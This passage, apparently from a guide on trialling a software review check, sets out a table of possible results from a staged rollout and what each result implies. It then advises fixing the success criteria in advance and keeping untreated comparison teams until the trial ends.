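| Forms are complete, but observers see few proper reviews, and just as many defects escape | The rollout failed, so the trial has not tested the check | Find out what stopped people, then repeat the trial |
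| Reviews take place, but reviewers miss the planted faults | The check cannot detect the problem | Rewrite it or train the reviewers |
| Reviewers find real problems, but just as many defects escape | Nobody has the time or authority to fix them | Give reviewers the power to hold an update, and engineers time to repair it |
| Reviewers find the planted faults and teams fix what they report, but just as many defects escape | The check covers the wrong problems | Replace it with one based on the defects that escaped |
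| Fewer defects escape in every group at the same time, including those still waiting | Something else has improved | Do not credit the check |

The company should write this table before the trial begins and state how much improvement would justify the reviewers' time. Otherwise, a manager who likes the check can explain away any bad result. The company also has to avoid ending the trial early. If the first three teams do well for two months, executives will want every team to start at once, which would leave no waiting teams for comparison.
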